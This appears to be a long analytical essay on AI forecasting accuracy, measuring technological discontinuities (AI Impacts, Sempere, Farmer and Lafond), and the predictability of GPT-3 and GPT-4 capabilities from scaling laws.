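*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces LEAP, a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. Most of its questions run to 2030 or later, but some for 2026 are already settled or nearly settled.

In late 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, five years early. The miss is less serious than it sounds because the test was small. A reader pointed out beneath the article that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the experts' median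 for 2026 corresponds to about two.

A model that solves 20% of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 about one time in six. A lucky result is even more likely when several companies submit models and only the best score counts. The experts' forecasts were too low, but 15 problems are too few to support a claim about five years of progress. The published figures also differ. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems.

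The forecast of METR's time horizon is more informative. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median predictions of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

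Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. On 2 April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, down from their earlier estimate of 5.5. Doubling every 5.5 months would have given about 4.3 hours by December, and doubling every 4 to 4.5 months would have given 5.5 to 6.4 hours. The panel had therefore forecast a slowdown, whether or not its members meant to. Much of this miss was forecaster error, and the jump with Mythos made it larger.

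Superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. Todd reports that it had reached $100 billion by July, so Cotra's forecast of $110 billion for three companies also looks low. In a smaller miss, most panelists expected 4% of work tasks to be done with AI help at the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%.

Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and in October 2026 he compared his own record with everyone else's. In his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were the only ones who mostly expected too much. He suggests that forecasters would have done pretty well by expecting whatever the company heads promised within six months to take six to 18 months. But he fitted that rule after the fact, and such a wide window is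 easy to hit. The rule also comes from 18 months of unusually quick progress, which makes anyone who habitually predicts early dates look more accurate.

Three results fell, or seemed likely to fall, inside the intervals of his own formal forecasts, and two were far above them. He forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, which was well above the panel's averages but still too low. His time-horizon forecast of 6 hours was on track in October. He had split the difference between an old trend and a new one, and he says he also gave too little weight to the chance that progress would speed up again. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by December 2026 may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

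### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, published a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The scenario includes many dated numbers, so people can check it. In February 2026, two of the group, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so something the scenario places a year after publication would take about 18 months. By July, with more data, they had raised the estimate to about 75%, or 16 months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives a range of 70 to 90%.

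These percentages depend on the averaging method. The 65% comes from grouping the predictions into categories. Averaging the individual predictions from the same data gives 75%, and their median is 84%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider these worse indicators. The result for the time horizon depends on which forecast it is compared with. The time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had put on the public graph, which contained an error.

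The clearest overestimate was again on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario predicted that the top score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation also lagged, reaching $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. Its revenue slightly exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion. The revenue gap then widened. Todd notes that the scenario predicted $38 billion in annualised revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

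Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario described the single most likely year, but their median dates were later because delays can be much longer than accelerations. Progress at three-quarters of the scenario's speed therefore doesn't mean that their forecast was a third too fast. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that companies would value more than their entire human software staff from late 2029 to mid-2028, because coding agents had improved faster than he and his co-authors expected.

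By November the comparison had reversed on one measure. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up coming from AI itself. If that is right, AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so this estimate is much less certain than the benchmark scores behind the 75%.

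### Where forecasters expected too much

The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament gives the best comparison between kinds of question. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions in 2019, and 69 had resolved by June 2023. Open Philanthropy published an analysis of the percentile at which each result fell in the crowd's forecast. If the crowd is unbiased, the results should spread evenly across the percentiles.

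Over all 69 questions, the forecasts showed no sign of bias because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Results on benchmarks fell too high in the forecast distributions, which means that progress beat the forecasts, while results on computing power and the number of research publications fell too low. Economic indicators came in slightly low, by an amount that chance could explain.

There is little evidence here that AI's effects on the world lagged behind its progress on tests. Some of the computing questions concerned a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. The largest misses on computing came from a spike in graphics chip prices, probably caused by pandemic shortages and cryptocurrency mining. Nearly all the questions closed before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and later revenue figures are evidence against such a lag.

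Famous predictions by individuals have a worse record than the forecasts of any of these crowds. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better than they did within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, whose work includes more than reading scans. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road the next year. Tesla opened a small service in one city in 2025.

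AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects such statements. By September 2026 it had graded five of its 11 entries and counted one success, the Olympiad gold medal. The failures were Hinton's prediction and three predictions for 2025: that AI would write 90% of code, that it would be smarter than any human, and that AI agents would join the workforce. Five is a very small sample, and grading yes or no on a fixed date counts a prediction that comes true nine months late as a failure, the same as one that never comes true. The ledger's results are therefore compatible with what Todd says about company leaders.

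### How selection distorts the record

The ledger's one success in five and the XPT's four underestimates in four both depend on which predictions were counted, and choosing a different list can produce a bias in either direction. The ledger's compilers look for the loudest predictions, which tend to be extreme. People who write about surprises select in the opposite direction, remembering the Olympiad but not the price of hydrogen.

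A forecasting question about a benchmark is worth asking only if models are still far from the top score and researchers care about the result. Companies are about to work on those same benchmarks, so the questions that contest organisers choose lean towards areas where scores are likely to rise fast. Progress looks less surprising across a wider range of tasks. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted dates for 32 milestones, including folding laundry and playing the game Angry Birds. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the survey as a whole "just right". AI had begun writing school essays, but laundry and Angry Birds remained unsolved.

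Any count of misses taken before the forecasts' deadline finds underestimates first, because the best score on a benchmark can go up but not down. A forecast of 14% for December 2026 is shown to be too low as soon as a model scores 33% in January, but a forecast of 90% can't be shown to be too high until the deadline, even if scores are stuck at 50%. This bias affects the LEAP results above and much of Todd's review, where the forecasts of 6 hours and $225 billion ran to the end of the year. The XPT and the AI Digest survey are safer evidence because their questions had reached their deadlines.

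Then there is the problem of shared causes. Epoch AI finds that scores on the AI Digest benchmarks move together, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying ability. If n forecast errors have an average correlation of ρ with each other, their mean is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With five benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, which is only an illustration, that comes to 1.7. Reasoning models alone could have pushed up most of the scores in the 2025 contests. The forecasters overlap as well, since the same few people enter several contests and read each other's arguments. Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, and its forecast for SWE-bench Verified erred in the same direction as the AI Digest crowd's.

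### The bias that remains

Forecasters still underestimated progress overall, though by less than the famous cases suggest. The AI Digest survey offers a rough measure, because its organisers fixed the questions in advance and its results include an overestimate. Across the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecaster expected a total gain of 4.4 log-odds units and models gained 5.5, measured from the o3 scores where there are any. Progress was about a quarter faster than forecast, or about 15% faster after correcting the Cybench baseline. In the 2021 contest, progress was nearly four times as fast as forecast on MATH and two and a half times as fast on MMLU.

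The AI Digest respondents were enthusiasts, so their results don't show that forecasters in general have improved that much. Forecasts for 2026 by LEAP's experts and superforecasters were again well behind actual progress. The bias toward underestimating progress seems to be large among generalists, smaller among AI experts, and close to zero or slightly reversed among people who already expected AI to transform the world within a few years. Even that last group underestimated revenue by half. Within the AI Digest survey, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate in their one-year forecasts than those who expected them later.

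Much of the remaining gap on benchmarks looks like forecaster error. LEAP's time-horizon medians are the clearest case, because they were already below a simple extrapolation when panelists made them. Such errors should shrink with feedback, as Todd says his did. For this reason, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. It points to a US intelligence programme that ran from 2011 to 2015 and identified better forecasters by scoring their predictions. The review treats it as an open problem whether such methods carry over to questions decades away, where forecasters would get their scores too late to learn from them.

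## How to measure whether progress jumped

Forecasting contests show how far off people's predictions were, but not whether progress broke from its trend. AI Impacts has looked for such breaks in records going back as far as the pyramids. It measures the size of a break by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate.

### Turning a jump into years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the procedure. Researchers choose a metric and collect its record values over time. For each new record, they estimate the rate of progress up to the previous one and extend it to get an expected value. They then divide the excess over that value by the rate. If r is the earlier rate, Δy the gain since the last record and Δt the number of years since then, the size of the jump is

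(Δy − rΔt) / r = Δy/r − Δt

Suppose a technology has been improving by 2 units a year, and then goes from 600 to 800 units in five years. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. If the earlier trend was exponential, the same calculation uses the logarithm of the metric.

Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, are a real example. After physicists discovered them in 1911, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose by about 0.41 K a year, reaching roughly 30 K in 1986. A year later, researchers found a ceramic that superconducts above 90 K. With these rounded figures, the jump is 60/0.41 − 1, or about 145 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts it at 140. Theory had not predicted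 the jump either, since physicists had understood it to rule out superconductivity above about 30 K.

The record then rose by 5.7 K a year, about 14 times as fast as before. Measured against that faster rate, the same gain would have been less than ten years ahead of schedule. The ceramic was therefore both a level jump and the start of a slope change.

The method leaves a lot to judgment. The researchers treat trends as linear or exponential unless they are very clearly something else, and usually don't look for a better fit. They calculate the rate of progress from two points, the start of the current trend and the latest record. They assume that progress has sped up only after two jumps in a row. A researcher also decides whether each jump is "robust", meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. If the earlier data are sparse or noisy, even a very large jump usually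 fails this test.

### What AI Impacts found

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 37 technological trends, though the project's statistics count 38. Ten events caused robust jumps of more than a century of progress, and five more caused jumps of ten to a hundred years that were also robust. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, but the earlier data were too unclear for this to be remarkable.

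| Event | Metric | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Paris Gun, about 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |

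Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one robust jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. On average, a trend had such a jump only about once every thousand years, yet these jumps accounted for 14% of all progress.

The researchers were looking for jumps, so the 32% doesn't apply to technology in general. They asked for suggestions on social media, offered a bounty, and received about 90 ideas, many of which they set aside for lack of data. AI Impacts calls the resulting frequency a loose upper bound for similar trends. It is loose partly because the researchers studied some trends over only a short period and may have missed earlier or later jumps.

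Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. If the pattern is real, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Some of the association is automatic, since a trend that turns sharply upward tends to produce a record far above the old line. MATH is a counterexample, because progress on it slowed after Minerva.

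### Sempere's estimate

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, wanted to estimate how often progress jumps in technologies that weren't chosen for having jumped. For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had ever jumped. He concluded that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He considered 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the list.

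He then guessed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving 4 in 50, or roughly 10%. To estimate a yearly rate, he counted the years to each technology's first big jump, starting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. The average was 88 years, which he converted to about 1% a year for technologies that ever jump. Multiplying 10% by 1% gives 0.1% a year for a technology we know nothing else about.

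When Sempere counts from the first mention of each technology instead of from 1750, the average wait is 1,055 years and the yearly rate is about a tenth as high. He also admits that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them.

Several readers raised objections to Sempere's article. One, from AI Impacts, noted that the organization had studied seven of the technologies he considered big jumps and had confirmed three as large and robust. That share is a little higher than the third he had assumed, and would raise his estimate from 4 in 50 to about 5 in 50. But the same reader pointed out that the list mixes broad fields, such as robotics, with single products, such as condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, so it will probably have a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. Sempere checked and found big jumps in 24% of both the broad and the narrow entries. There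 were only 12 big jumps in total, so this is weak evidence that breadth doesn't matter.

Another reader thought the distinction between jumps and gradual progress was nearly useless, because almost any development looks gradual with enough archival research, and gradual progress can still overwhelm people who weren't following it. The reader's example was European ships, which improved step by step but appeared suddenly to the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he hadn't explained jumps away like this. He counted radar as a jump, even though it went through several versions during the Second World War, because it progressed so fast. The reader is right that gradual progress can cause a shock, but that shock comes from not watching the trend, so it is still worth finding out whether someone who was watching would have had warning.

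For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to a 30% chance of a large and robust jump and, if there is one, a 2% chance per year of it happening. He says he had no principled method for this adjustment. One of his reasons was that the language model GPT-3 might already have been a jump, though other readers disputed this.

### Chess and image recognition

AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress in either of the two AI trends it studied. For chess, it used Elo ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which played programs against each other on standard hardware. On the Elo scale, the same difference in points means roughly the same odds of winning at any level.

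From 1984 to 2007, the best chess program's rating rose by about 57 points a year. It then rose 303 points in one year, from 2935 at the end of 2007 to 3238 at the end of 2008. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken about 5.3 years, so the best program was about four years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* explains that the association had started using a faster computer just as a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program gained about 120 points at the time. If we subtract those points, Deep Rybka 3 was only about two years ahead.

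The best rating hardly moved for the next five years. At the end of 2013 it was 3241, slightly below the 3275 that the old trend implied. So the jump made a few years of progress arrive early but didn't change the longer-term rate.

ImageNet was a yearly competition in which programs labelled photographs. Each program had five guesses per image, and the organisers counted an error if none was right. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a large convolutional neural network. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) lists the winning error rates as 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% for AlexNet. The runner-up in 2012 had 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner.

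The size of AlexNet's jump depends on how one expresses the error rate.

| Scale | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 2.9 |
| Log-odds | 0.12 | 0.57 | 3.7 |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 0.089 | 0.453 | 4.1 |
| 1 divided by the error rate | 0.33 | 2.22 | 5.7 |

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet's jump at 3, 4 or 6 years of progress at the earlier rate, depending on which of three scales is used. Log-odds is not one of the three. AI Impacts prefers the logarithm or reciprocal of the error rate to the error rate itself, because reducing errors from 50% to 49% is easier than reducing them from 2% to 1%.

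All of these figures depend on a single earlier change, the 2.4-point drop in the error rate between 2010 and 2011. If the 2011 winner had got 27% wrong instead of 25.8%, the jump measured in percentage points would have been almost 8 years instead of 3. The later results are more informative. Most teams switched to convolutional networks in 2013, and the best error rate fell to 11.7%. In logarithms, that is nearly four times the gain from 2010 to 2011, and in 2014 the error almost halved again. Describing AlexNet as a jump of three to six years leaves out that it was the start of a faster trend.

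The ten-year threshold is also much harder to reach in a field that moves fast. At the ECI's slower rate of 6 points a year, a jump equal to ten years of progress would be 60 points, three times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. So the absence of such jumps in AI doesn't mean that progress is smooth in the everyday sense.

### Checking a jump against noise

A record can be years ahead of its trend by chance, so we also need to know how far such trends usually stray. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

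y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks accumulate, so if a shortage pushes the cost above its earlier trend this year, next year's change starts from the higher cost.

A forecaster with m past yearly changes averages them to estimate μ, then extends the trend τ years ahead. The variance of the forecast error is

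K²(τ + τ²/m)

The K²τ term comes from the τ future shocks, and the K²τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift. That estimate is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m. Extending it for τ years multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ².

For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes. For a forecast ten years ahead, the variance is 0.15² × (10 + 10²/33), or 0.293, and the standard deviation is 0.54. The central forecast is that the logarithm of the price falls by 1, which takes the price to 37% of its starting value. The 95% range runs from about 13% to 106%, so even with 33 years of data it narrowly includes no improvement.

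Farmer and Lafond tested the model by forecasting from past dates and comparing the forecasts with what followed. The data covered 53 technologies, mostly chemicals but also transistors, solar panels and DNA sequencing. They made more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years, each using only the five yearly changes before its start date. The errors grew with the forecast horizon τ much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. High shocks tend to follow high shocks, and when Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well. For solar panels, the parameter raises the ten-year standard deviation from 0.54 to 0.73.

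They found little evidence of heavy tails, meaning extreme errors that occur more often than ordinary shocks would produce. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

This is reassuring, with two reservations. Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement over their full record, including the years being forecast, so the sample probably underrepresents trends that died out. Each series also follows a single technology, so it can miss a jump that happens when one technology replaces another. When aircraft replaced ships as the fastest way across the Atlantic, the speed record jumped by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the previous rate, but neither the series for ships nor the one for aircraft needed to show a break.

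The same test works for chess, because Elo is close to a logarithmic scale. From 1984 to 2007, the yearly gains had a standard deviation of about 49 points. The gain in 2008 was 246 points above the average, or about five standard deviations, so it was almost certainly not noise. Without the 120 points from the new computer, the gain was about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, which is unusual but much weaker evidence of a jump.

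There was only one yearly change before AlexNet, which is too little data to estimate K. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also noisier, with K about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. ImageNet's rate of 0.089 would imply a K of about 0.09. With m = 1 and τ = 1, the variance is 2K², which puts AlexNet nearly three standard deviations above the trend. This is only a rough guide, because winning scores in a new competition may well be noisier than the cost of chemicals. But it suggests that a jump can fall far short of AI Impacts' threshold and still be too big to dismiss as chance.

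### How the metric changes the answer

The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. That was a huge advance for a short message, but a ship would have been quicker for anything longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts found a 2,085-year jump because it chose a message of 140 characters.

Whether progress jumped can depend on the metric. Nuclear weapons were a vast jump in energy per weight, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in energy per dollar. The size of a jump also depends on whether the earlier trend is treated as exponential or linear. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful, and in 1945 nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. Using these rounded figures, the jump equals about 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate if the trend was exponential, or 3 million years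 if it was linear.

Taking logarithms can make a jump larger as well as smaller. Sempere's earlier work, *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, examines the record time for travelling around the world. The aeroplane flight that broke the record in 1931 is a jump of 11 years when measured by the time itself, and 40.5 years when measured by its logarithm. For Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961, the jump is 1 year by the first measure and 27.5 by the second. The logarithm is more sensible here because the linear trend would eventually predict negative travel times.

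The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, may be the most extreme case. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship weight. But warship size had been growing more like a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. Sempere gets about 40 years from its length, partly because no ship exceeded it until 1899. That figure compares the ship with later ships rather than with the earlier trend.

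A metric can also fail to show steady progress until that progress crosses a threshold. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but none could set a transatlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then aircraft were so much faster than ships that the record jumped at once. Grace thinks people could have predicted the similar jump from missiles, because a missile needs a certain speed to cross an ocean and rocket speeds were visibly catching up.

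In AI Impacts' data, metrics for a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other metrics. Builders can push one feature to an extreme by sacrificing others, as the makers of the Paris Gun did with accuracy and payload to increase its range. A benchmark score may be more like a single feature than a measure of overall usefulness. If so, jumps on single benchmarks should be fairly common.

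### Gaps between data points

A metric might rise by 1 unit a year for decades and then by 5 units a year. Someone who measures it every year sees a gain of 5 units, which is a jump of four years ahead of the old trend, and then another jump of the same size. Two jumps in a row are enough for AI Impacts to adopt the faster trend, so no jump reaches ten years. Someone who measures the same progress only after three years of fast growth sees a gain of 15 units and records a jump of 12 years.

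Land speed records show that closely spaced data can hide a change in the rate of progress. Jet-propelled cars raised that rate from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year, yet no record jumped ahead by ten years of progress when measured against a single trend line through all the records. AI Impacts finds four such jumps when it divides the same records into several shorter trends.

Sparse data can make gradual progress look like a jump. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to jump ahead by more than a thousand years of progress, but AI Impacts suspects it lacks records of the machines in between.

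Farmer and Lafond's formula shows how much the gap between data points should matter. For solar panel prices, the error in a forecast one year ahead has a standard deviation of 0.15, or 1.5 years of progress, so a ten-year jump between two yearly data points would be more than six standard deviations. If the data points are ten years apart, the standard deviation is 7.3 years of progress, allowing for the tendency of shocks to repeat. The price would then get ten years ahead of its trend by chance about one time in twelve.

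### Whether to hold spending constant

The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. The jump in explosive power is enormous if we measure progress per year, but smaller if we measure it per dollar of research. Still, no amount of spending on chemical explosives would have matched nuclear fission, which was a new source of energy.

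One of Sempere's readers wanted to separate jumps in AI spending from jumps in AI technology, because spending is easier to foresee. His example was a secret government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which he estimated would cost about $1 trillion. That was 10,000 times his estimate of about $100 million for the largest AI projects at the time. Given how fast AI developers were then increasing their computing power, the secret project would have been just under four years ahead. Another reader objected that several of AI Impacts' historical jumps also came from sudden investment. Both readers are right, because a jump caused by money is just as surprising to the people who have to live with the result, but a forecaster who can see the budgets has a chance to predict it.

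The chess list partly controls for spending, because the association tested programs on standard hardware. It therefore leaves out Deep Blue, the specially built IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. But when the association upgraded its computer in 2008, the gains from the new hardware looked like progress in software.

A more general approach is to replace time with some measure of accumulated effort. Under Wright's law, a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from this law with forecasts from time alone, and found the Wright's law forecasts only slightly better. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount, so knowing cumulative production would have prevented few surprises. But production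 isn't research spending, and it often grows at a steady rate, in which case it adds little information beyond the date. A sudden change in effort would make the two forecasts differ, but few makers of industrial chemicals have had a large, sudden increase.

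## GPT-3 and abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In May 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2 had the year before. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes it as the largest neural network trained up to that point, by more than a factor of ten. Branwen recalls that most people, himself included, were surprised that such a large increase did not run into diminishing returns. This is a recollection, not a recorded forecast, but OpenAI published results for eight sizes of the model, so we can check what the smaller ones implied about the largest.

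### What GPT-3 could do

GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next token of a text. Researchers had usually fine-tuned such models for each task, adjusting their parameters on thousands of examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) left the parameters unchanged. They put some solved examples into the prompt (50 sums, in the case of addition), added a new problem, and had the model continue the text. This method, called few-shot learning, allows one model to attempt any task that somebody can write down.

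Whether the examples helped depended on the model's size. On LAMBADA, the test of predicting a passage's last word on which scores had risen sharply in 2016, examples lowered the smallest model's score from 42.7% to 22.0% and raised the largest model's from 76.2% to 86.4%.

Few-shot scores on arithmetic changed far more abruptly with size than scores on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge.

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | TriviaQA |
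|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 0.15% | 7.0% |
| 350 million | 4.1% | 0.45% | 16.3% |
| 760 million | 3.5% | 0.30% | 26.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 0.55% | 32.1% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 0.75% | 42.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 0.90% | 51.6% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 8.4% | 57.5% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 80.4% | 71.2% |

Accuracy on three-digit addition stays below 1% while the models grow fiftyfold, then reaches 80%. Memorisation doesn't explain the jump. Brown and colleagues found fewer than one in a hundred of the test sums in the training text, and the model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1.

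The rise is a little less abrupt than it looks on a graph. Each score comes from 2,000 sums, so the smallest model got 3 right and the 6.7-billion-parameter model got 18, while always guessing the most likely total would get about 2. The models were improving before the jump, but a test of 100 sums would have missed it. OpenAI also trained no models between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Measured in log-odds, the score rose fastest relative to size before GPT-3 itself. It rose by 2.3 units when the size roughly doubled from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters, and by 3.8 units over the next thirteenfold increase.

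### The smooth fall in prediction error

Training directly reduces a quantity called the loss. For each token of a text, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.30. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text.

Four months before GPT-3, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) showed that a language model's loss falls as a power law in model size, amount of data and computing power (compute). Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponent for compute is about −0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by roughly 11%. GPT-3's loss stayed close to such a curve for two more orders of magnitude. Anyone who had extrapolated the published trend would have forecast GPT-3's loss well, so on this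 measure the surprise that Branwen describes was due to forecaster error.

But an 11% reduction in loss isn't enough to predict which problems a model will solve. Lukas Finnveden tried to connect loss to benchmark performance in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. He sorted the GPT-3 benchmarks into 11 categories, rescaled each so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant his estimate of the best possible score, and plotted the results against the logarithm of the loss. Most categories improved in nearly straight lines and at similar rates, and GPT-3 scored about as well as the smaller models' results implied it would.

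OpenAI's graph of average benchmark performance bends upwards sharply at the largest model. Finnveden found that much of the bend came from weighting, because ten of the benchmarks were arithmetic, while the average category had four or five. When he weighted the categories equally, the bend became much milder.

Three categories did not fit straight lines: arithmetic, unscrambling words, and ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool language models. Finnveden explained the first two as narrow tasks, which a model gets systematically right once it has learned the trick. He concluded that scaling alone was less likely to cause great surprises on broad tasks, but might still do so on narrow ones. This is reasonable, but, as he notes, researchers choose benchmarks of suitable difficulty for current models, which explains some of the similarity between categories.

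He also had to guess the shape of the curves beyond GPT-3. Eight noisy points can't show where an S-curve will start to flatten, so he fitted both straight lines and S-curves. Under either fit, reaching near-perfect scores seemed to require at least a thousand times more compute.

### Predictable overall, unpredictable in particular

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argues that a developer can predict how far a larger model's loss will fall, and that the model will do better on average, but not which specific abilities it will gain. The paper compares this to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a particular day. Performance on one task can change quickly while overall performance changes slowly, because any one task is a tiny part of what a model can produce.

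The paper gives two examples besides GPT-3's arithmetic. DeepMind's Gopher models did little better than guessing on MMLU at every size below 6 billion parameters, and the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. This is weak evidence of abruptness, because the comparison skips an almost fiftyfold range of sizes. Google's program-writing models are a better example. They improved very little as their size grew a hundredfold, and then the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the size only doubled, from 68 to 138 billion parameters.

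Ganguli and colleagues also point out that a model can have abilities nobody has looked for. A company fine-tuned GPT-3 for a fantasy role-playing game called AI Dungeon, and players discovered that they could get the model to produce text on any topic with the right inputs. Better extrapolation can't predict a surprise like this, because there are no earlier scores to extrapolate from.

### GPT-4's advance predictions

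OpenAI tested how far prediction could go with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Shortly after training began, its researchers predicted the final loss on a body of the company's own code that they had kept out of the training data. They used the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is compute, b is negative, and c is a floor that more compute can't remove. The models they fitted it to had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows the final loss almost exactly on the predicted curve.

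They also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. For these they used

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, E is the average over problems, and α and k are positive constants. The logarithm makes very low pass rates informative, since a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%. OpenAI recorded the predictions before training finished, for six groups of problems sorted by difficulty. The published graph, for the third-easiest group, shows a very accurate forecast. OpenAI reports that the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

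A recorded forecast that holds over a thousandfold increase in compute is much stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. But the method only works if small models solve each problem at least occasionally. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, where an ability is most likely to appear suddenly.

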